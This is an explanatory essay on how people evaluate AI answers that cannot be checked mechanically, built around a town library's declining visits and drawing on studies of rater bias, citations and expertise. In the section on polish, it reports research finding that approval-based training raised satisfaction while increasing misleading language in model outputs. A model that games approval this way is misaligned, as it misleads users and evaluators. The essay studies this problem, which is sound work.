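# How people judge the quality of AI-generated answers that cannot be checked mechanically

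## What it means to judge an answer that cannot be checked mechanically

People who use AI systems have to decide whether the answers they get are any good. For some answers, a procedure such as a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key can settle this without human judgement. This is called mechanical verification. For example, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems, together with a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. But if a town library has lost a third of its visitors and asks an AI system what to do first, no program can accept or reject the reply. A person, the evaluator, has to read it and form a view. Anyone who judges AI-written philosophy, policy advice,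 criticism or research plans is in the same position.

### The library

The library in this imaginary town has a common problem. Its annual visits fell from 90,000 four years ago to 60,000 last year, while book loans fell by only a tenth. In the first of those years, the library began closing at five instead of eight to save on staff. Nobody has asked the people who stopped coming why they did. The council has now offered £40,000, enough for one new measure this year, and wants the librarian to recommend what to do first.

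The librarian has three AI-generated answers to judge.

- **Answer A** is to reopen until eight on weekdays. Visits began to fall when the evening hours went, and people with jobs or schoolwork can rarely come before five. It runs to two plain paragraphs.
- **Answer B** is a programme of events with a social-media campaign. It has six headings and confident prose, and it would suit any library in any town.
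- **Answer C** is to spend six weeks telephoning two hundred people whose cards have lapsed, before any money goes on a remedy.

A careful reader can infer from the loans figure that borrowers still come, so the missing visitors probably used the building for something else, such as a desk, a computer or company. But there is no answer key for marking the three. Open-ended tasks generally lack one because they have so many possible correct responses that nobody can list them all, as the AI engineer Chip Huyen explains in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*.

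### From quick checks to disputed standards

Questions differ in how much work it takes to check an answer compared with producing one. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A good set of tests also makes it easy to check code that would be tedious to read. Someone has to write the tests first, and Wei treats that preparation as a way to make later checks easier.

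Even at this end of the range, people still have to use some judgement, because a checker verifies only the statement they give it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, written after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider read the Lean statement to see whether it expressed the intended result. It did, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search. The theorem matters a great deal to theorists but speeds up nothing in practice, and the Lean check doesn't establish either of these points.

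Some answers take about as much work to check as to produce. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, gives the example of translation, where being sure of a translated paragraph more or less requires translating it again. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did. Yang calls the use of a second AI system as a checker circular, because when checking is nearly as hard as solving, it is unclear how much credibility the second system adds.

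Some answers can be checked only by waiting. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a population. The same is partly true of the library question. If the library reopens in the evenings, the door counter will show within a year or two whether visits recovered. But the town can try only one answer, so the counter will not show what would have happened under Answer B. A new bus route could also change the number of visits either way.

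For some questions, people also disagree about the standard itself. This disagreement can be hard to see because an answer may adopt one standard without saying so. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person asks whether we should fear death and the model replies that the fear is natural but not useful, which answers an easier question. The library answers also contain unstated choices. Answer B makes sense if every visit counts equally, so that a crowd at one concert matters as much as a teenager who comes to revise each evening. A councillor who thinks the library exists to get children reading might reject all three answers, and visitor numbers could not prove that councillor wrong.

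Questions on the same subject can fall at different points on this range. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how their answers are evaluated and places "semi-verifiable" tasks, which allow partial checks, between tasks with exact checks and fully open-ended generation. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof formalized in Lean, but a mathematician still needs to read a proof that has no formal version. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night in October 2026. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) picks out three results and marks two of them as formalized in Lean.

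Experts can also make part of an open question checkable. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) discusses DeepResearch Bench II, a test of AI research reports. Its makers used survey articles by experts to draw up detailed criteria for which facts must appear and which inferences count as real analysis. Such criteria make answers comparable and failures easy to locate, but they do not test whether a system could have reframed the question better. The librarian could write a similar list (costs under £40,000, explains the loans figure, sets a date for review), and an answer could meet every item and still be wrong about what to do first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that people who confuse the criterion they care about with the metric that stands in for it can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate.

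### Whether it is all a matter of taste

If people dispute the standard, there may be nothing to get right. David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* states this view with some force before arguing against it. On this view, only one of a thousand conflicting opinions about a matter of fact can be true, because they concern something outside the mind, but a thousand different sentiments about the same poem can all be right, because a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. An evaluator who prefers Answer B would therefore have told us something about themselves but nothing about the answer.

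The view has more popular support than philosophers long assumed. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, surveyed over 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most do not treat their own judgements of beauty as right or wrong for everyone. They also describe an earlier study in which French students read about several kinds of disagreement. For disagreements over a painting or a song, most students chose the option that it makes no sense to speak of correctness, as they did for the taste of food. This is decent evidence about what people believe, but weaker evidence about whether they are right. The studies also concern beauty, which is only a small part of what matters when spending £40,000.

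Hume replies that nobody consistently applies the principle that all tastes are equal. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain. People treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in quality. So two sensible councillors may disagree for years over Answers A and C, but both can dismiss a proposal to start by repainting the front door.

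This reply is weak because it relies on consensus. In the same sentence, Hume treats Addison's superiority over Bunyan as equally plain, and few critics today would agree. His story about wine is more convincing. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as discerning if nobody had emptied it.

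Nobody will ever verify most answers to questions like the library's, but some are still better than others. Answer B fails to account for the opening hours, which is a flaw even if no reader notices it. Only a narrower set of questions depends on values, such as whether the town wants a quiet library or a lively one.

### What a score is made of

Suppose an evaluator marks an answer out of ten. A simple model splits the mark into four parts:

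observed score = quality + severity + bias + noise

A score should measure an answer's quality. Where people dispute the standard, quality has to be defined by a stated one, such as "most likely to bring regular visitors back". Severity is the evaluator's general tendency to score all answers high or low. Bias is what an answer gains or loses through surface features such as length or polish. Noise is whatever would change if the same person scored the same answer again next week. The score that evaluator *j* gives answer *i* is the sum of these four parts: xᵢⱼ = qᵢ + sⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

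*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar model to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to rank AI systems. It treats a system's score as hidden quality plus systematic bias plus noise. It has no term for severity, which is needed to model human marking.

Noise, severity and shared bias behave differently when several people mark the same answers. Averaging reduces noise. If a single mark is typically off by one point, the mean of five marks is off by about 0.45 and the mean of a hundred by 0.1. Differences in severity cancel when the same people mark every answer. But if a stern marker scores Answer A and a lenient one scores Answer C, two equally good answers will get different marks. Having one person compare the two directly avoids this. Adding evaluators does not reduce a bias they all share, so the mean settles on the wrong number.

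This is why judgements can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how much repeated judgements, or different evaluators, agree, and validity is how closely the judgements track quality. To illustrate the difference, we can assign true qualities to the three library answers, which no one could do in practice, and have five people mark them.

| Answer | True quality | Five evaluators' marks | Mean mark |
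|---|---|---|---|
| A: reopen in the evenings | 8 | 5, 5, 6, 5, 5 | 5.2 |
| B: events and a campaign | 4 | 8, 8, 8, 9, 8 | 8.2 |
| C: ask the lapsed visitors | 7 | 6, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6.2 |

No two evaluators differ by more than a point on any answer. All five rank B first and A last, the reverse of the true order. Polish raised Answer B's score by about four points, and plainness lowered Answer A's by about three. A sixth evaluator with the same habits would agree with the other five, and someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

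An AI judge, a model that evaluates answers, can fail in the same way. Huyen reports a 2023 experiment in which adding examples to the prompt raised the consistency of OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge from 65 to 77.5 per cent. The experimenters acknowledged that a consistent judge might repeat the same mistakes. Consistency still matters, because marks that are mostly random cannot measure anything.

### How to measure agreement

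The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is how often pairs of evaluators give the same verdict. In the 2023 work that Huyen cites, humans agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with humans 85 per cent of the time. These figures mean little unless we know how often the evaluators would have agreed by chance.

How much an agreement rate shows about shared judgement depends on how often people would agree by chance. If two people each pass 90 out of 100 answers at random, without reading them, both will pass about 81 of the answers and both will fail about one, so they will agree on about 82 per cent. If the task is instead to pick the better of two answers, and chance alone would produce agreement half the time, then 82 per cent agreement is evidence of shared judgement.

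A chance-corrected coefficient takes the luck out. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how much the evaluators would disagree if someone assigned the same marks to the answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the evaluators disagree more than they would by chance. Alpha is about 0 for the two people who pass answers without reading them and about 0.64 for the two who compare answers in pairs.

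Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement, which matters for marks on a scale, by using squared differences. In the library table, only 60 per cent of the pairs of marks match exactly, because an eight beside a nine counts as a mismatch. The squared difference averages 0.4 between two marks for the same answer and about 3.7 between two marks drawn from anywhere in the table, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/3.7, or roughly 0.89. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8. The five evaluators meet that threshold even though they chose the worst answer.

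A low alpha is also hard to interpret. The evaluators may be careless, or they may want different things from a library, and it is impossible to tell which from the coefficient alone.

As answers become quicker to produce, judging them takes a growing share of the work. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that AI now generates a full paper in minutes, while reviewers spend hours on each submission. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects more papers in a field where colleagues already too often count them.

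## What evaluators look at when they judge a single answer

Answer B, the events programme with the social-media campaign, has a weak point that is easy to miss. The claim that visits fell because residents no longer know what the library offers appears under its first heading. The whole plan depends on this claim, and nothing else in the answer supports it. Suppose the answer also has nine references and a budget that adds up to £38,500, and the librarian has twenty minutes to judge it.

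In that time the librarian will read the answer to understand it, form an impression, check a few claims, test whether the argument is coherent, compare the answer with some idea of a good one, and stop. Real evaluators jump between these steps and cannot always report them. *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process* (2006) reports a study in which examiners thought aloud while marking GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about sixteen. It distinguishes slow judgements, in which an examiner deliberately applies one rule after another, from quick ones that run in parallel and are hard to put into words. An evaluator's stated reasons may therefore leave out much of what influenced their judgement.

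### Reading and first impressions

An evaluator who reads an answer for sense should learn what it recommends, why, and whether it addresses the question. This fails when the evaluator takes familiar words as a sign that the answer fits the question. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged four chatbots' responses to 23 prompts over three rounds. Two analysts judged the same material first and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments. All five were academics in communication technology, and the evaluators did not know which chatbot had written which response. One prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. A chatbot suggested three blossom festivals that would be over by then and mentioned the problem only at the end. The evaluators rarely flagged misplaced material of this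 kind and often treated it as a bonus.

Evaluators form a first impression at about the same time, from features they can see without knowing the subject. Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief. In the last round, several prompts asked about things that do not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly stated that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and no evaluator objected.

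With three evaluators from one field and no control condition, the study can show that this happens but not how often. Public preference votes give a better idea of the size of the effect. Voters choose between two answers instead of judging one, but their choices still show which features they favour. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who had typed in a question and read replies from two anonymous AI systems with web search. They estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning, on a scale where zero means no association. Length scored 0.334 and the number of citations 0.209. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one that was a unit ahead in length on the study's normalized scale would win about 58 per cent of the time, and one that was a unit ahead in citations would win about 55 per cent.

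Some of this preference is surely reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more. The link with length was about half as strong for simple factual questions, where there is less to add. The preference for citations is harder to justify. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used an AI pipeline to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations scored 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Voters apparently responded to the presence of a citation and seldom to whether it supported the claim, although the analysis is correlational and cannot prove this.

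Specialists are better judges, at least under good conditions. *SciArena* (2025) reports 20,832 votes by 102 published researchers on AI answers to scientific questions. The number of citations had little effect (0.039), while supporting citations helped (0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt about as much (−0.154). Hou, Daumé III and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separating the number of citations from the variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in number lowered it by 3.5. Length made no clear difference.

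Expertise is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers also had an hour's training, and the organizers removed headings, bullet points and bold type from the answers before anyone saw them. Removing such formatting may therefore be part of the solution.

Tone also affects trust. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Mark Steyvers and others in which people trusted an AI answer more when it used phrases such as "I am sure" or gave a longer explanation, even if the longer explanation was less accurate. Answer B is confident throughout, including in the sentence about what residents know.

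### Checking a few claims

A spot check is the first step that brings in information from outside the answer, and many people skip it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 38 per cent of users of AI systems said they always verify what they get, 51 per cent said they do so selectively and 11 per cent said they never do. These are self-reports, and the 38 per cent figure is hard to believe if it means checking every claim. One participant's reasons for checking were the cost of an error, the limits of their own knowledge, and how illogical the answer seemed. The third reason is a problem because a fluent answer seldom seems illogical, even when it is wrong, and so seldom prompts a check.

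Chatbot answers also often lack links that readers could follow. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. Of the answers included in this part of the analysis, 31.9 per cent attributed something to a source, but only 1.33 per cent contained an explicit web address. A phrase such as "studies show" invokes the authority of a source without giving the reader a way to look it up.

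A quick check of a citation may confirm that the paper exists but miss that it is irrelevant. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, told three models to cite an entry in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for every claim about a set of rare nerve and muscle diseases. The models had no search tool. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, produced 577 different entry numbers. About 6 per cent did not exist, 79 per cent belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, and 15 per cent belonged to papers in the right field. A doctor who checked only whether the paper existed would have passed 94 per cent of these citations. Newer systems that search the web should do better, but the irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* came from such systems.

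A cited paper may be on the right subject but not support the claim. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that draws its citations from a database of verified sources, and had an AI model compare 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts cited for them. The abstracts directly supported 53 per cent of the claims and contradicted two. The other abstracts were on topic but did not directly support the claim.

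How much a successful spot check proves also depends on how the evaluator chose the claim. Suppose five of Answer B's twenty checkable claims are false. An evaluator who checks three at random will find at least one false claim about 60 per cent of the time, so random checks are a decent test for general carelessness. But if the only false claim is the one about what residents know, three random checks will miss it 85 per cent of the time. The librarian could confirm that the budget adds up, that a cited report exists and that a nearby town did run a concert series, and be reassured about the plan even though the claim it depends on is false.

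It is better to check the claim that would change the recommendation if it were false. The evaluation in *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on an interface for checking long AI answers, encouraged some of this selectiveness by giving participants exactly five checks per answer. They had to pick what was important to verify, give a reason for each verdict, and leave a note for the next person on what remained uncertain. If the librarian can check only one thing in Answer B, it should be the first heading.

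### Testing coherence and consequences

The librarian can do much of that check without an outside source by assuming that the claim is true and asking what else would follow. If residents had forgotten what the library offers, borrowing should have fallen roughly in proportion to visits, but it fell far less. Answer B also doesn't explain why residents would have become forgetful in the same year that the library cut its hours.

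Old door-counter records could settle more of the question in ten minutes, if they show the hour of each visit. If 25,000 visits a year used to take place after five, the shorter hours could account for most of the 30,000 lost, and Answer B would look doubtful. If only 5,000 did, Answer A would look doubtful as well. This check is more useful than confirming the budget again because it could show that the librarian's preferred answer is wrong.

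Tests like these provide evidence of quality because a weak answer would probably fail them. A causal claim that fits the loans figure is evidence of this kind, and so is an objection that the answer raises and then meets with something specific, such as an estimate of how many visitors the events would bring on a weekday compared with evening opening. A paragraph headed "Potential challenges" with a line about the weather is little evidence that the plan has been thought through, because any AI system can add one to any plan.

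Coherence can mislead evaluators in two ways. First, a false answer can be coherent, so checking for coherence can only rule answers out. Second, readers can make an answer seem more coherent than it is. Oliveira and colleagues observed that fluent, well-structured text led their evaluators to fill gaps, smooth over contradictions and accept speculation as reasonable elaboration. One chatbot planned a journey to a meeting and allowed spare time for reaching the departure station but none for arriving at the meeting, yet the evaluators rated the answer mostly positively. Similarly, a librarian who knows that the town has many new residents may supply the missing support for Answer B without noticing that it came from outside the answer.

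### Comparing with a remembered standard

An evaluator judging a single answer still compares it with something, usually a rough idea of what a good answer would contain, and that idea depends on what the evaluator knows. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services to write criteria for AI answers. The participants wrote a first set after seeing only the request, and could revise it after reading three AI outputs.

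The experts' first criteria were mostly about substance. A dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users asked for clear ingredient lists, plain language, headings and bullet points. Both kinds of criteria are legitimate, since people need to be able to follow the advice. But lay users cannot easily write criteria for errors they do not know are possible.

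After reading the outputs, the experts moved towards the lay users' concerns. Before seeing any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or whether the text was understandable. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about understandability. Some of the later criteria were improvements, such as one expert's rule against the paleo diet after a model had recommended it. Others only endorsed features the outputs happened to have, such as a bulleted list. With ten experts, the exact figures mean little, but the shift is a concern because an answer has an unfair advantage if it shapes the standard people judge it by.

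Evaluators can also conflate separate standards. In *Plausibility as Failure*, they answered separate questions about correctness, depth, relevance, bias and other qualities, but in practice they merged these into a few overall impressions. A score for correctness might reflect how detailed or recent the answer seemed. For a prompt about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest score for relevance because the answer had no timetable. Another made the same complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave full marks without comment.

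People are fairly consistent in their own judgements. When the researchers in *SciArena* judged the same pairs again after two weeks or more, they repeated their own verdicts 94 per cent of the time, while a second expert from a similar background agreed 82 per cent of the time. Each person's remembered standard seems to be stable, but others only partly share it. The librarian therefore has good reason to write down two or three requirements before opening any of the answers. One such requirement, "Explains why loans held up when visits did not", would be enough to rule out Answer B.

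### Stopping

There is no rule for when an evaluator has checked enough. Hong (2026), in *When AI Output Becomes “Good Enough”*, interviewed university students and found that for quick summaries and coding they tended to accept whatever worked, while for research and complex writing they questioned and revised more. This is sensible if the stakes are clear at the start. But the library question looks like a quick one, even though a mistake would lose a year and £40,000.

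Time pressure also limits what evaluators can check. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, paid 420 people to compare answers of roughly 250 words each. A set of fifteen pairs took 25 minutes on average, or 100 seconds a pair, which is barely longer than it takes to read both answers. The researchers sensibly did not ask these judges about factual correctness, because checking it requires a close comparison with the sources. Many quick ratings of AI answers must have the same limit.

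Designers have tried to make checking more efficient. *VArify* (2026), a tool for questions in food science, shows users a summary of the evidence before it reveals the answer, and shows details only where something looks doubtful. The paper leaves open whether this reduces the work of verification or just moves it elsewhere. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, three neurologists rated answers with traceable sources between 0.67 and 1.65 points higher for verifiability. That is encouraging, but people can find an answer easier to verify without judging it any more accurately. Explanations and critiques written by an AI system add another difficulty, because the evaluator then has a second fluent text to judge.

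### Why polish means less than it did

A feature is evidence of quality only if good answers have it more often than bad ones. Suppose a polished report once took days to write, and 80 per cent of good reports were polished but only 20 per cent of bad ones. If half of all reports were good, a polished one had an 80 per cent chance of being good. Then a free tool arrives that can polish any report, and the figures rise to 95 and 90 per cent. If half of all reports are still good, a polished one now has a 51 per cent chance of being good, barely better than a report picked at random.

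Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids made in 2023 on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. The bids were made before and after the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a cover letter to fit the job. Before the tool, letters that closely matched the job description were more likely to get a reply. Afterwards, the correlation between a close match and a reply fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters lost much of the benefit. Employers gave more weight to work histories, which are harder to fake but also favour established workers. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, so the tool may not be the only cause of these changes.

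*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

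The reversal may reflect how Kusumegi and colleagues detected AI use. They relied on the wording of abstracts, which they acknowledge almost certainly misses authors who edit heavily, so their AI-assisted group may contain many people who accepted whatever the model wrote. The Freelancer.com data fit this explanation, since most workers submitted the generated letter with little or no change, and those who spent longer editing were more likely to get an offer. On average, the referees were not misled by the prose. Either they judged the science instead, or some of them had started to penalize prose that sounded machine-made.

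If every answer were polished, surface features would be useless as signs of quality, but training on approval can make them misleading. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the kinds of answer that raters prefer. In the scoring model above, a rating contains both quality and bias, and training raises whichever is easier to raise. Voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so a model trained on such votes would learn to add citations but would learn almost nothing about choosing ones that support its claims. Hou and colleagues point out that pairwise preferences are essential to training as well as ranking.

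Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of training could raise human approval without raising correctness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent over the baseline. In a test called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A high satisfaction score is therefore poor evidence of an honest answer, though the result does not prove that every model trained on approval gets worse in this way, and a careful reader might still notice the misleading language.

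### When surface features still help

People still have good reasons to judge an answer by its surface. Nobody can investigate every answer, and a glance takes little effort. For most of history, surface quality was also informative, as the older cover letters and the unassisted preprints suggest. Someone who understood a problem could usually write about it more clearly than someone who didn't, and imitating that clarity took nearly as much work as understanding the problem.

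Judging an answer by a surface feature is defensible as long as that feature is harder to produce for a bad answer than for a good one. Fluency no longer meets that condition, and length never met it very well. A reference that leads to the right passage still does, but the evaluator has to look beyond the surface to check it. Visible faults also remain useful. In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that specialists marked down answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list. Such a mismatch is quick to spot and suggests that nobody checked the text. A perfect reference list is much weaker evidence of quality, since bad answers now normally have one too.

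Judging by impression is also easier to defend when little is at stake. A librarian choosing a title for a poster can go by what sounds right. It also makes sense to skim fifty answers and discard those that contradict themselves, as long as none are discarded for their plain style.

Reversing the old rule and treating polish as a sign of emptiness would be a mistake. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship, and recommends judging manuscripts by their quality and by whether someone takes responsibility for them. Many scientists use these systems because English is not their first language. The five evaluators in the earlier table took about three points off Answer A for being plain, and taking three points off Answer B for being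 smooth would be the same error. The problem with Answer B is its sentence about what residents know, which would be just as wrong in clumsy prose.

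## When expert judgement deserves trust

Suppose the librarian shows the three answers to a retired head of a county library service, who says at once that Answer A is right but can't quite explain why. Her certainty might come from forty years of watching who uses a library and when, or from a fondness for the way libraries used to be run, and she would feel equally sure either way.

### How judgement becomes skilled

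In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when experts' quick judgements deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of professionals. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. On this account, a person using intuition recognises that a situation resembles earlier ones and recalls the answer from memory.

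Chess meets both conditions. Everything that matters is on the board, and a bad move usually leaves the player worse off within the hour. Masters learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about 10,000 hours.

Some diagnostic tasks in medicine meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. By going through particular cases with them, researchers identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. But feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease, and his predictions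 came true.

Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years comparing experts' long-term forecasts with those of untrained newspaper readers, and the experts did no better. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict.

Kahneman and Klein do not discuss philosophy, but their conditions seem to support trusting a philosopher's opinion that an argument fails more than the same philosopher's opinion about which theory is right. Bad arguments have recurring faults, such as a word that changes its meaning between premise and conclusion. A colleague can quickly point out such a fault in a seminar, and the author can usually see it. But no outcome ever shows a philosopher whether a theory of free will was true, so the feedback on that is approval from other philosophers,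 who may share the same fashions. Hume thought philosophy was more exposed to fashion than poetry, since Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes might each give way to the next, while Terence and Virgil kept their readers.

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. The retired librarian has probably learned who comes in at six in the evening, because she saw those visitors every working day. But she may have seen only two or three branches lose their evening hours, each in a year when other things changed too, so her forecast of next year's visits deserves less trust.

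Her confidence does not help separate the two. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate. Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, so thin, repetitive evidence can make someone very confident. An evaluator could become very confident about Answer B because all six headings repeat one unsupported idea.

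Some philosophers are more sceptical about experts in general. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. Some evidence supports this scepticism. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, simple formulas predicted outcomes better than professionals in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in only eight. Kahneman and Klein reply that most of these studies involved noisy situations with weak cues, where a formula does better largely because it is consistent. Their reply is a good defence of nurses and chess players, but it gives little reason to trust expert advice on questions with weak cues, where people often want it most.

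### How an outsider can tell who judges well

These conditions help identify tasks at which people can become skilled, but an outsider still has to find someone who has the skill. Hume gives five marks of a good critic: good sense, sensitivity to small details, practice, wide comparison, and freedom from prejudice. He says the joint verdict of such critics is the true standard of taste.

The usual objection to Hume's definition is that it is circular. If good books are the ones good critics admire, and good critics are the ones who admire good books, the definition can't be used to identify either. Hume himself asks how to tell real critics from pretenders. He answers that this is a question of fact, which people can investigate and argue about like any other.

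Hume's answer works for some of the marks. Without knowing which library answer is best, the librarian can find out how many reopenings an adviser has worked on, how many rival plans the adviser has compared, and whether the adviser sells events. The librarian could also test for delicacy by planting a small error in a budget. Good sense is harder to check, because the librarian needs good sense about libraries to recognise it in someone else, so part of the circularity remains. Hume also accepts that good critics may differ in temperament without being at fault, as a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty.

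Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and knows too little to judge the matter directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

| Kind of evidence | In the library case | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The consultant cannot explain why loans held up | A practised debater may have a reply to everything |
| Agreement from other experts | Six more consultants favour events | All six may have taken the same course |
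| Ratings and credentials | The retired librarian has a professional qualification | It may certify skill in cataloguing |
| Interests and biases | The consultant sells event programmes | People with an interest can still be right |
| Track record | Visits rose at two of the three branches she reopened in the evenings | Three branches are few, and a school may have opened nearby |

When two experts disagree, much of what they say is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But the novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this can be a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, since coaching can produce them.

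Chatbots weaken this kind of evidence further, because they can reply fluently to any objection within seconds. A reply is more useful if it includes something the novice can check, such as the loans figure.

Goldman also warns against trusting a view just because many people hold it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Likewise, a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

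All five kinds of evidence are weakest where outsiders cannot recognise success. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen called such fields "cognitive islands" in a 2018 paper. On a cognitive island, only an expert can recognise an expert, because outsiders have no test of their own and no connected field provides one. Ethics and the appreciation of art are plausible examples. The library question is not really an island, because anyone can read a door counter.

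Outsiders still have some ways to look for good judges on such subjects, so Nguyen does not conclude that expert advice is useless. But he describes a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. People with poor judgement choose poor experts, whose advice makes their judgement worse, and they then choose even poorer experts with more confidence. The same could happen to someone who picks an AI system because they think good philosophy is solemn and full of technical terms, since each conversation would strengthen that preference.

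### Recognising better work than one can produce

People could escape this trap if they could recognise work better than their own. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog asserts that they generally can. The essay points out that seeing that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at his level. One reader, commenting on Forethought's site, asks why anyone should believe the general claim, which is not obvious.

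Kahneman and Klein offer some evidence that people can recognise a good answer they did not find themselves. The chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but weaker players could see that their ideas were sound when someone led them through the moves. Kahneman and Klein also describe a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Hume similarly observed that readers with only a faint sense of beauty can still enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out.

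These examples support a narrower claim than the essay needs. Anyone can quickly check the answer to the puzzle, and players can try out a chess move on the board. A counterexample in philosophy is also quick to understand, even though it may take a genius to find. There is no such quick check for a judgement that a whole moral theory is correct. The weaker chess players also had a guide who was right, and a guide who was wrong might have convinced them just as easily. Most of Parfit's readers knew his reputation before they opened the book.

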